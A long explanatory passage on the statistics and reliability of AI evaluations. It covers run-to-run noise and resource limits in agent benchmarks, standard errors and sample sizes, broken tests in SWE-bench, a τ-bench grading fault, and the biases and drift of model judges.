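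The standard deviation of a handful of run totals is a rough estimate. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with an average of 17.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. Yet many individual tasks flipped between pass and fail, and with two attempts per task the agent solved 23.9% of tasks at least once. If x is the agent's chance of solving a given task, the average of x is 17.9% and the average of 1 − (1 − x)² is 23.9%. The difference, 0.06, is the average of x(1 − x), which is the run-to-run variance per task. If tasks flip independently, the standard deviation of a run's score should be √(0.06/300), or 1.4 points, almost three times the reported figure. The six totals were probably close together by luck. Wang recommends estimating run noise from task-level results, which give a much steadier estimate.

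Bjarnason and colleagues studied a single benchmark and agents that solved between 16% and 64% of it. Noise between runs has to shrink as scores approach 100%. If tasks vary independently, an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or about 1 percentage point. The scaffolds in the study also kept the full history of each attempt, while many commercial agents shorten it as they work, which has unknown effects on noise.

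### What extra memory does to a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own memory and processing power, and the benchmark recommends how much of each to provide. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed exactly the recommended amounts and immediately shut down any container that exceeded them, so a brief peak in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

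The engineers then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from the strict limit (1x) to no limit. The table gives p-values for the success rate where the company reports them. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra resources had no effect.

| Change in limit | Infrastructure errors | Rise in success rate |
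|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | just under 2 points (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | almost 4 points |
| 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra headroom mainly removes noise. Containers survive brief peaks in resource use, and the score changes little because, according to Anthropic, most attempts that crashed at 1x would not have reached a correct solution anyway. Above 3x, infrastructure errors fall by only another 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, those attempts would explain less than half of the rise in the success rate. The rest must come from attempts that did not crash at 3x but still failed. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run heavy test suites, so approaches that had failed began to work.

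One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others program the mathematics directly and need much less memory. The limit determines which approach succeeds, so a score under a tight limit partly measures how efficiently a model uses memory. A buyer whose agents will work on small machines may want to measure this.

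The p-value of 0.40 does not rule out a real change in the score between 1x and 3x. If it comes from an ordinary comparison of two rates, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and the results are compatible with a true rise of 5 points as well as with none. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran each configuration or which version of Claude it used. It found an effect in the same direction in its other models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

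In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company gives no p-value. If the attempts varied as much as those of Devstral-2, the strongest model in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. The effect would then probably be real, but only just distinguishable from run noise.

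*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) separately supports the larger effect on Terminal-Bench. Removing both memory and time limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across models, mostly because of a handful of tasks. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until labs document and match their set-ups. It reasons that moderate differences in resources move the score by almost 2 points, on top of ordinary sampling error of 1 to 2 points. Most published scores have more sampling error than that. At a pass rate of 50%, a single run through the 89 tasks has a standard error of 5.3 points, and a 95% interval of ±2 points takes about 2,400 independent attempts, or 27 per task.

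Other settings can also matter far more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found a 20-point gap between scaffolds running the same model, GPT 5.4, on Terminal-Bench, and the gap closed with a longer time limit. A 5-point lead based on a single run from each of two labs may therefore mean very little, but even a 2-point lead can be reliable if one team runs both agents many times on the same machines and limits its claim to those tasks.

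### Run noise and the effect of configuration

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared run noise with the effect of users' choices in setting up an agent. The agents had to find and operate published scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies (a measure related to their distance) from images. The main experiment combined four levels of information for the agent with three ways of reasoning, four instructions about checking its own work, three time limits and three model sizes. The researchers ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 18,240 attempts.

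In the main experiment, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. This figure covers three of the four tasks and includes only "genuine attempts", which beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Including the other completed attempts raises the share to about 61%. Both figures exclude attempts that ran out of time, because those have no score. Across all four tasks, 19% of attempts in the main experiment ran out of time.

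Neither percentage carries over to other tests, because both depend on how different the configurations are. If the configurations had all used similar instructions, they would have accounted for less of the variance, and run noise for a larger share. The amount of noise also depended on how much information the agent received. On the galaxy task, about nine in ten completed runs without extra information failed to beat a trivial answer by the set margin, while every completed run with a full recipe matched the reference score. The percentages also come from only four tasks in two sciences, which is a narrow basis for a general figure.

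The results show that five runs can leave a configuration's average score very uncertain on a difficult task. The 95% interval around the average extended in each direction by about 13% of the distance between a trivial score and the reference score on two of the tasks, and by 92% on the galaxy task.

### Standard errors when attempts are related

The formula for the standard error of a pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes n independent attempts. Ten attempts at one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about other tasks, because they share that task's difficulty. For n tasks with K attempts each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

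(V + W/K)/n

where V is the variance between tasks in the chance of success and W is the average run-to-run variance per task.

With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The within-task variance W is therefore 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a single attempt is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 for the between-task variance V. Treating ten runs as 5,000 independent attempts gives a standard error of 0.7 points. The correct figure for new tasks of the same kind is 1.6 points, and more runs on the same 500 tasks cannot bring it below 1.5.

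The same problem arises when tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the scores that belong together:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

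When scores come in groups of equal size m and have correlation r within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). The increase on MGSM corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The online shop's conversations are also grouped, because one customer may open several about the same order.

### Two agents 2 points apart

Suppose agent A solves 310 of 500 tasks in one run (62%) and agent B solves 300 (60%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40)/500), or 3.1 points.

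A paired comparison uses the difference between the agents on each task, which removes the difficulty they have in common. Suppose both agents solve 250 of the tasks, only A solves another 60, and only B solves another 50. Tasks with the same result for both agents contribute nothing to the gap, and its standard error is

√((0.12 + 0.10 − 0.02²)/500) = 2.1 points

This agrees with Wang's rule of thumb, based on many benchmarks, that the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one score, which is 2.2 points here. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.1 to 6.1 points, so one run of each agent doesn't show which is better.

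How much additional runs help depends on the claim. Suppose two agents' scores each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, as Devstral-2's did at an average of 63.5%. Run noise contributes √2 × 1.1, or 1.6 points, to the 2.1-point standard error of the gap between them. The choice of tasks contributes the remaining √(2.1² − 1.6²), or 1.4 points.

| Runs per agent | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind |
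|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

If A still leads by 2 points after ten runs each, the interval for these 500 tasks is 1.0 to 3.0 points, so A is clearly better on them. The interval for new tasks is −0.9 to 4.9 points, and it would include zero even with unlimited runs.

Published advice on how many runs to use often covers only a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ at the 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. At their median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap takes 36. This is enough to show that one agent does better on SWE-bench Verified, but the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about whether it would also do better on other software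 problems.

### More tasks or more repeats

For new tasks, Miller gives the number of tasks needed for the same chance of detecting a gap Δ as

n = 2.8² × (V + W/K)/Δ²

where V and W now describe the difference between the two agents. In the example, V is about 0.10 and W about 0.12. With one attempt per task, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 4,300 tasks. Ten attempts per task reduce this to about 2,200 tasks but raise the number of attempts per agent from 4,300 to 22,000.

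If new tasks cost nothing, the best use of a budget is therefore to attempt as many tasks as possible once each. But writing and checking tasks is usually expensive. Let c be the cost of a new task divided by the cost of one attempt by both agents. The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to (V + W/K)(c + K), which is lowest at K = √(cW/V). If c is 20, the best number of repeats is about five.

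When the benchmark already exists, another reason to repeat a few tasks is to learn how much runs of the same task disagree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they would agree. With a limit of 1,100 outputs, the researchers run every task once and run 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. The disagreements within these pairs show how much the unseen runs could change the score.

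They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and compared it with a method that uses the same budget to sample randomly from all the planned runs. Their intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 31%. The intervals apply only to the planned runs on the existing tasks, not to new tasks.

Teams also save money by running only part of a benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find the smallest share of tasks that would usually lead to the same choice between agents as the full benchmark. On AppWorld, 15% was enough, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, running 95% of the tasks still left 27% of the comparisons undecided. A team therefore can't assume that a share that works on one benchmark will work on another.

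### Failures that have not appeared

Suppose the shop's staff read 300 randomly drawn conversations and find none in which the assistant disclosed another customer's data. The formula for the standard error gives zero here, which is obviously too optimistic. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

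(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just below 1% would mean almost 200 disclosures in a month with 20,000 conversations.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and each scenario either always or never causes a disclosure, the shop has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. The bound also depends on how many disclosures the reviewers recognise. If they recognise only half, the rate they can detect is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 2%. Like the shop's resolution rate, the bound applies only to the population the shop sampled.

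### Errors that every run repeats

Averaging more runs reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a tight time limit lowers an agent's score by 4 points from what it would be under customers' conditions, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. If the tasks are fixed, the 95% interval around a single run's score contains the true score about a quarter of the time, while the interval around the average of ten runs almost never contains it.

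Faulty tests have the same effect. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Repeated runs can reveal that a model judge is inconsistent, but not that it makes the same mistake every time.

Evaluators can uncover some of these errors by changing the conditions between runs. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure the effect. It suggests spreading runs over several times and days, so that an error specific to one afternoon shows up as variation between runs. Running the agents on a second hosting service or with a second grader can reveal errors specific to the first in the same way. But changing the conditions does not make up for inputs missing from the test set, such as the shop's questions about product recalls.

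## How graders behave on inputs they were not built for

Researchers find errors that a grader repeats in every run by having people recheck its verdicts or by giving it outputs whose correct grade they already know. In these studies, exact checks misgrade solutions that the checks' designers did not anticipate, while model judges' verdicts depend partly on things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first.

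### Tests that reject working solutions

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the history of open-source software projects. Each task has one set of tests that fail before the problem is fixed and pass afterward, and another set that should pass both before and after the fix. Agents see neither set. Project members wrote the tests to confirm a particular change, so some tests check details that the problem description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. A fix that works equally well but differs in those details then fails.

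OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had often failed over 64 runs, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks it didn't audit.

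That is still well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. One of Epoch's reasons was that the benchmark includes only problems whose fixes the project's maintainers accepted. An accepted fix shows that the problem can be solved, but not that the tests would pass a different valid solution. Expert review had also missed many of these faults. When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair tests. It is hard to tell from reading a test which valid solutions it would reject, and much easier once capable agents have produced some.

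In the six months before the audit, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 faulty tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect agent would score about 84%. But an agent can pass faulty tasks by guessing the expected details or remembering the original fix from its training data, so small gains near the top may have little to do with programming skill.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks, their tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about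 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault, with tests that check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. The benchmark therefore combines tests with low sensitivity and tests with low specificity, so a plausible total score can contain many errors in both directions. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, while the agent-assisted review considered 72.6% of the tasks sound. Even if such a model solved every sound task, at least 7.7 points of its score would come from broken tasks, or 14.4 points by the engineers' count.

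Strict matching can also make a system look less stable than it is. Suppose the online shop rewords its assistant's instructions, and the assistant starts to write delivery dates as "14 March" instead of "2026-03-14". A check that looks for an exact match with the stored date now fails every reply, even though all the dates are right. The score drops sharply, and the shop may conclude that the assistant is oversensitive to small changes in its instructions.

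### Passing the tests and being fit to use

A project might reject a patch (a proposed change to its code) even if the patch passes all the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied this with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

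The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the problem itself, according to a summary, daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. In the last two cases, the tests passed code that didn't work, but they were never meant to measure code quality. A team that reads the pass rate as the share of usable patches is using the same grader to measure a different quantity.

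Maintainers are also noisy graders. LeadDev reports that METR mixed in human-written patches known to be good, to see how often maintainers approve those. If they approve 70% of the known good patches and 35% of the AI-written ones, dividing 35 by 70 gives an adjusted rate of 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a specificity of 1, so it assumes maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approve one bad patch in ten, the formula gives (0.35 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or about 42%.

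METR's study shows how much test results overstate a first attempt's usefulness to these three projects. METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do. A human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, but the agents could not.

### A check that read the wrong database

A fault in the grading software can affect nearly all tasks at once, whereas the faults described so far affect particular tasks. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a grading fault while using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline by changing database records.

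The benchmark grades an attempt by comparing the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced, and by checking the agent's replies for required text. To compute the reference result, it resets the database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the database in that state. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. But Chen's software graded each attempt separately after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself. As a result, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database comparison.

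Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 attempts on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly, which is good evidence that it was faithful. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The last column of the table is derived from the two scores.

| Agent | Score with the fault | Corrected score | Failed attempts that the faulty check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
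| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drops from first place to third. If the check had accepted the same share of every agent's failures, it would have narrowed the gaps but kept the order, as the shop's lenient judge did when it compared two versions of the assistant. The shares differed because the fault affected only the database comparison. The check still caught replies that lacked the required text, and attempts that ran out of steps never reached the faulty code. Agents whose failures were mostly wrong database entries therefore gained the most.

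DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led by only 0.3 points in the faulty scores, too little to make it a clear leader. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. The interval is wide because the experiment used only 30 tasks. The corrected scores do not separate the two Qwen models at the top.

Quick tests of the grader can catch this kind of fault. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and so should a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling. Grading an attempt should also leave the database unchanged. Chen built eight such checks and ran them on deliberately broken versions of the grading code. The checks caught the fault in 54 of 57 usable combinations of fault and test setting. Chen wrote all the faults, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown faults the checks would find.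 The method also could not be applied to a second benchmark without changing that benchmark's software.

The database comparison in the τ-bench check works in any language, but the text matching depends on the language of the reply. If the online shop began to serve customers in French, it could keep a check that looks up refunds in its records, but it would have to rewrite one that searches for "your refund is on its way".

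### What judges do when only the form changes

Model judges should cope better with new wording and layouts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing whether they do. The software rewrites responses in ways that should leave the grade unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding blank lines, and in ways that should reverse it. The researchers tested four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

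The table covers three of their four benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, judges mainly give yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response is harmful, and on PERSUADE they grade school essays from 1 to 6. Each figure is the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the judges. The layout row averages the results for three kinds of change.

| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
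|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded repeatedly | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| New layout | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Reversed meaning | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting do more damage than changes in wording. Their figures support this on HarmBench, but the order is reversed on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, the judges did slightly worse on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones, so nothing suggests that the formatting caused the misses. Each test also used only about ten responses, so a share near one half has a standard error of 16 percentage points for a single judge. Averaging over four judges helps only partly because all four graded the same responses. The safest conclusion is that the same judge can be fairly steady on one task and erratic on another.

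The PERSUADE figures look worse than they are because a grade of 4 instead of 5 counts as a complete miss. On repeated, unchanged essays, the judges were off by 0.4 to 1.1 grades on average. Errors of that size may be tolerable for a school tracking whether essays are improving overall, if they cancel out, but they matter a great deal when the school sets a pass mark of 4.

The last row of the table is needed to interpret the others, because a judge that approves everything is also unaffected by layout and paraphrase. Stability is useful only if the judge also changes its verdict when the content changes. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on 78% of reformatted responses but on only half of those whose meaning had been reversed.

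On the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the judges read records of agents at work. The researchers had planted violations of the grading criteria in 16 records and edited another 16 to comply. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 compliant records. Each judge was right on 26 of the 32 records, or 81%.

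Two judges with equal accuracy can give different scores in use. Suppose 80% of the records are good and each judge keeps the error rates it had in the test. The first judge would pass 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 31% = 81% of the records, and the second would pass 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 63%. If only 20% were good, they would pass 44% and 25%, and the second judge would be closer to the true share. Sixteen records of each kind are too few to estimate these error rates precisely, but the example shows why sensitivity and specificity are worth reporting separately.

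### Noise that should lower accuracy

Another way to test whether a judge uses the content is to destroy it gradually. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, measure a model's accuracy on clean inputs and then on increasingly noisy ones. In texts they drop words, swap letters and add typos, and in tables of numbers they add random amounts to the entries. They run each noise level five times, fit a straight line through the results and test whether it slopes downwards. If accuracy stays level as the information disappears, the model was probably not relying on it.

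The experiment used GPT-5-mini on standard labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the results apply only by analogy to judges that grade the work of other AI systems. Accuracy fell significantly on all four text collections. On tables of numbers, it fell in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 numerical prediction tasks.

A level line may mean that the model memorised a well-known data set, relied on an irrelevant pattern, or was so close to guessing from the start that noise could hardly make it worse. Khomiakov and Frellsen ran 124 of the classification tasks again without noise, and accuracy was generally lower on those with a level line. This fits all three explanations, and it supports using the test as a warning because the model is a poor choice for the task under any of them. Results on these tasks also varied less from run to run.

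A line showing that accuracy falls as noise increases is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems, because accuracy ought to fall when so many words are missing that nobody could tell what a review says. A drop is a defect when the text has a few typing errors and any reader can still understand it. One straight line through all the noise levels mixes these two cases. The shop's customers make a few typing errors, so the shop should check separately whether accuracy drops at the lowest noise levels.

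### Repeatable and wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges chose the better of two answers to the same question. To measure repeatability, the researchers ran the same comparisons several times at temperature zero, without reusing stored responses. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far one position's share of wins was from 50%.

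Of 16 judges tested for repeatability and position bias, two had a repeatability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the comparisons. Every answer appeared once in each position, so differences in quality cannot explain this.

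The combination that Norman and colleagues call a paradox is easy to produce. A judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself every time, but if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, it is right only half of the time.

Repeatability does set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a judge passes a particular output with probability a. Two independent runs then give the same verdict with probability

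r = a² + (1 − a)²

The judge's accuracy on this output is a if the output is good and 1 − a if it is bad. It can't exceed the larger of the two, which is

(1 + √(2r − 1))/2

If two runs of a judge agree 82% of the time, its accuracy is at most 90%. The limit also holds for averages over many outputs, because the square root curve in the formula bends downwards. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a judge that gets every verdict wrong also agrees with itself every time. A team can therefore reject a judge for low agreement, but it needs other evidence of accuracy before trusting a consistent one.

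Teams can also make a judge more repeatable just by lowering its temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But a judge that is usually wrong about an output at temperature 1 will be wrong about it nearly every time at temperature 0.

Showing each pair in both orders is a better test, and it needs no human labels either. The study compared MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, with JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human labels on 84% of MT-Bench pairs and with the correct answers on 66% of JudgeBench pairs. Reversing the order changed its verdict on 8% of pairs in MT-Bench and 25% in JudgeBench, which was a clear warning. Average repeatability across the 16 judges hardly changed, falling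 from 0.943 to 0.911. Claude Opus 4.6 had higher agreement on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, 96% compared with 85%, and fewer of its verdicts changed with the order.

The two judges scored almost the same on MT-Bench but 30 points apart on JudgeBench. All 21 judges agreed with the MT-Bench labels between 79% and 85% of the time, so those scores are very little help in choosing a judge that can recognise a factual error. The study used one set of instructions and only English texts, and it ran several of the newer models with their reasoning step switched off. Those models might have done better with it on.

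All 21 judges showed almost no preference for long answers, a bias that earlier studies had found. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge. This may not hold under other grading instructions.

### New models and new questions

Some developers train a judge on graded examples, which can make a small model as accurate as a much larger one. The examples come from the AI models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when newer models replace them. They trained three base models in three ways to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult maths problem. The training solutions came from older, weaker models, and the researchers then tested the nine judges on solutions from newer, stronger ones.

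All nine judges were less accurate on the newer solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and by 3.6 on average. The drop could mean that the judges' training was out of date, but mistakes by stronger models may also be harder for any judge to spot. Two other results suggest that outdated training was a cause. Judges trained on the newer solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than the old judges. In eight of nine cases, these newer judges also did worse on the older solutions than on the newer ones, which would be odd if the newer solutions were simply harder to judge.

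Unfamiliar questions lowered judges' accuracy more than unfamiliar models did. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new solutions to problems from its training set with its accuracy on problems it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points and by almost 5 on average. A judge may have learned the answers to its training problems, which would inflate its accuracy on them. For the shop, this means a trained judge needs a new check when customers start asking about a product recall, even if the assistant has not changed.

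The judges in this study had 8 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the solutions came from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Trends were similar on a second data set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The study did not examine large general models that work from written instructions alone, so its figures can't be used to estimate how fast those models become outdated.

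*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges, which decide whether a response is harmful, on a more extreme mixture of inputs. Four judges graded responses that four open models gave to harmful requests under several kinds of adversarial prompting. The researchers compared the verdicts with 6,642 human labels (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless). They examined shifts from the judges' original validation in the prompting method, the model that responded and the topic of the request.

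On a subset of 2,746 responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and prompting method, average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports 53% in one place and 57% in another. The effect of the prompting method also depended on the model. With one prompting method, the same judge correctly graded 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's, so a single correction for the prompting method would not have worked.

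Changing a judge's threshold (the score above which it calls a response harmful) did not solve the problem. The researchers calculated how often a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For one judge and one responding model, this ranged from 48% to 64% across prompting methods. At 50%, the scores rank responses no better than chance, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

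These results are less general than the title suggests. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people label only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of the unflagged responses and 55% of the flagged ones, and one response in ten is flagged. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 55 = 94.6%. The high agreement with people in earlier validations is therefore compatible with the near-random accuracy in this study. But the number of harmful responses an evaluation reports depends on the flagged responses, and people labelled only 22% of those as harmful.

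The four judges were also older, specialised models, so the result may not apply to current general models. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply with the request, even if the instructions in it would not work. A judge built to detect usable instructions would label that response as not harmful, which is correct under its own definition.

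The study's more widely useful finding is that the judges were almost unanimous on several kinds of request and still consistently wrong. When the other three judges had all misgraded a response, one judge's accuracy dropped from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed the same. Averaging over several judges does not remove these shared mistakes.

### Which changes break which grader

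Suppose the shop can grade refund conversations with either an exact check, which looks up whether the refund appears in the order records, or a model judge, which reads the conversation. The table shows how the evidence bears on this choice.

| Change | Exact check on the records | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers write in another language | No effect | Error rates may change |
| A new assistant model lays out its replies differently | No effect | Some verdicts may change |
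| The assistant settles a complaint with a voucher instead of a refund | Rejects a good result until someone updates the rule | Can accept it |
| Customers ask about a product recall | Has no rule for grading the answer | Gives a grade of unknown accuracy |
| The assistant promises refunds but does not issue them | Rejects them correctly | May accept them, because the conversation looks fine |
| Staff change when the check reads the records | May misgrade almost everything | No effect |

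The exact check depends on how the shop records a good result, and the judge depends on how a good conversation looks, so neither is more robust in general. The shop will have to keep updating the check if it expects its assistant to find new ways of settling complaints, and keep rechecking the judge if it expects new languages and styles.

The two also differ in how hard their errors are to repair. Once Chen had found the fault in the database comparison, replaying the stored actions was enough to regrade every attempt, and nobody had to read the conversations. OpenAI's engineers could read a test and work out which solutions it would reject. A model judge has no rule that the shop can read in this way. The shop can test the judge on cases where the correct grade is known, such as a conversation in which the assistant achieves nothing, or a good conversation edited so that the refund never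 arrives. These will expose gross faults with little effort. To find out how often the judge is wrong about this month's customer conversations, the shop still needs people to grade some of them.

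## How test scores compare with performance in the field

Even if a grader scores a test accurately, the system may still do much better or worse in use. To measure the difference, researchers score the same system under test conditions and then on data from later use. One of the most detailed comparisons is of a small sensor model, and its method also applies to other kinds of AI.

### Two mines and 34 months

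Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, studied models that locate a person in a mine, where satellite signals don't reach. Ore slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a smartphone can record the distortion as its owner walks past. The models use a few seconds of these recordings to predict which of 95 locations the person is in. For each location, the researchers calculated the share of the model's predictions that were correct, then averaged these shares across all locations. The score runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.01.

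The test got harder in stages. The table shows median scores in the first mine, an old silver mine, for the same 112 configurations (combinations of input type, model size and other settings).

| Stage | What was new to the model | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing: training and test data came from the same recordings | 0.99 |
| New device | The phone | 0.80 |
| New person | The phone and the person carrying it | 0.53 |
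| 34 months later | A phone released after training, the person, and the later date | 0.34 |

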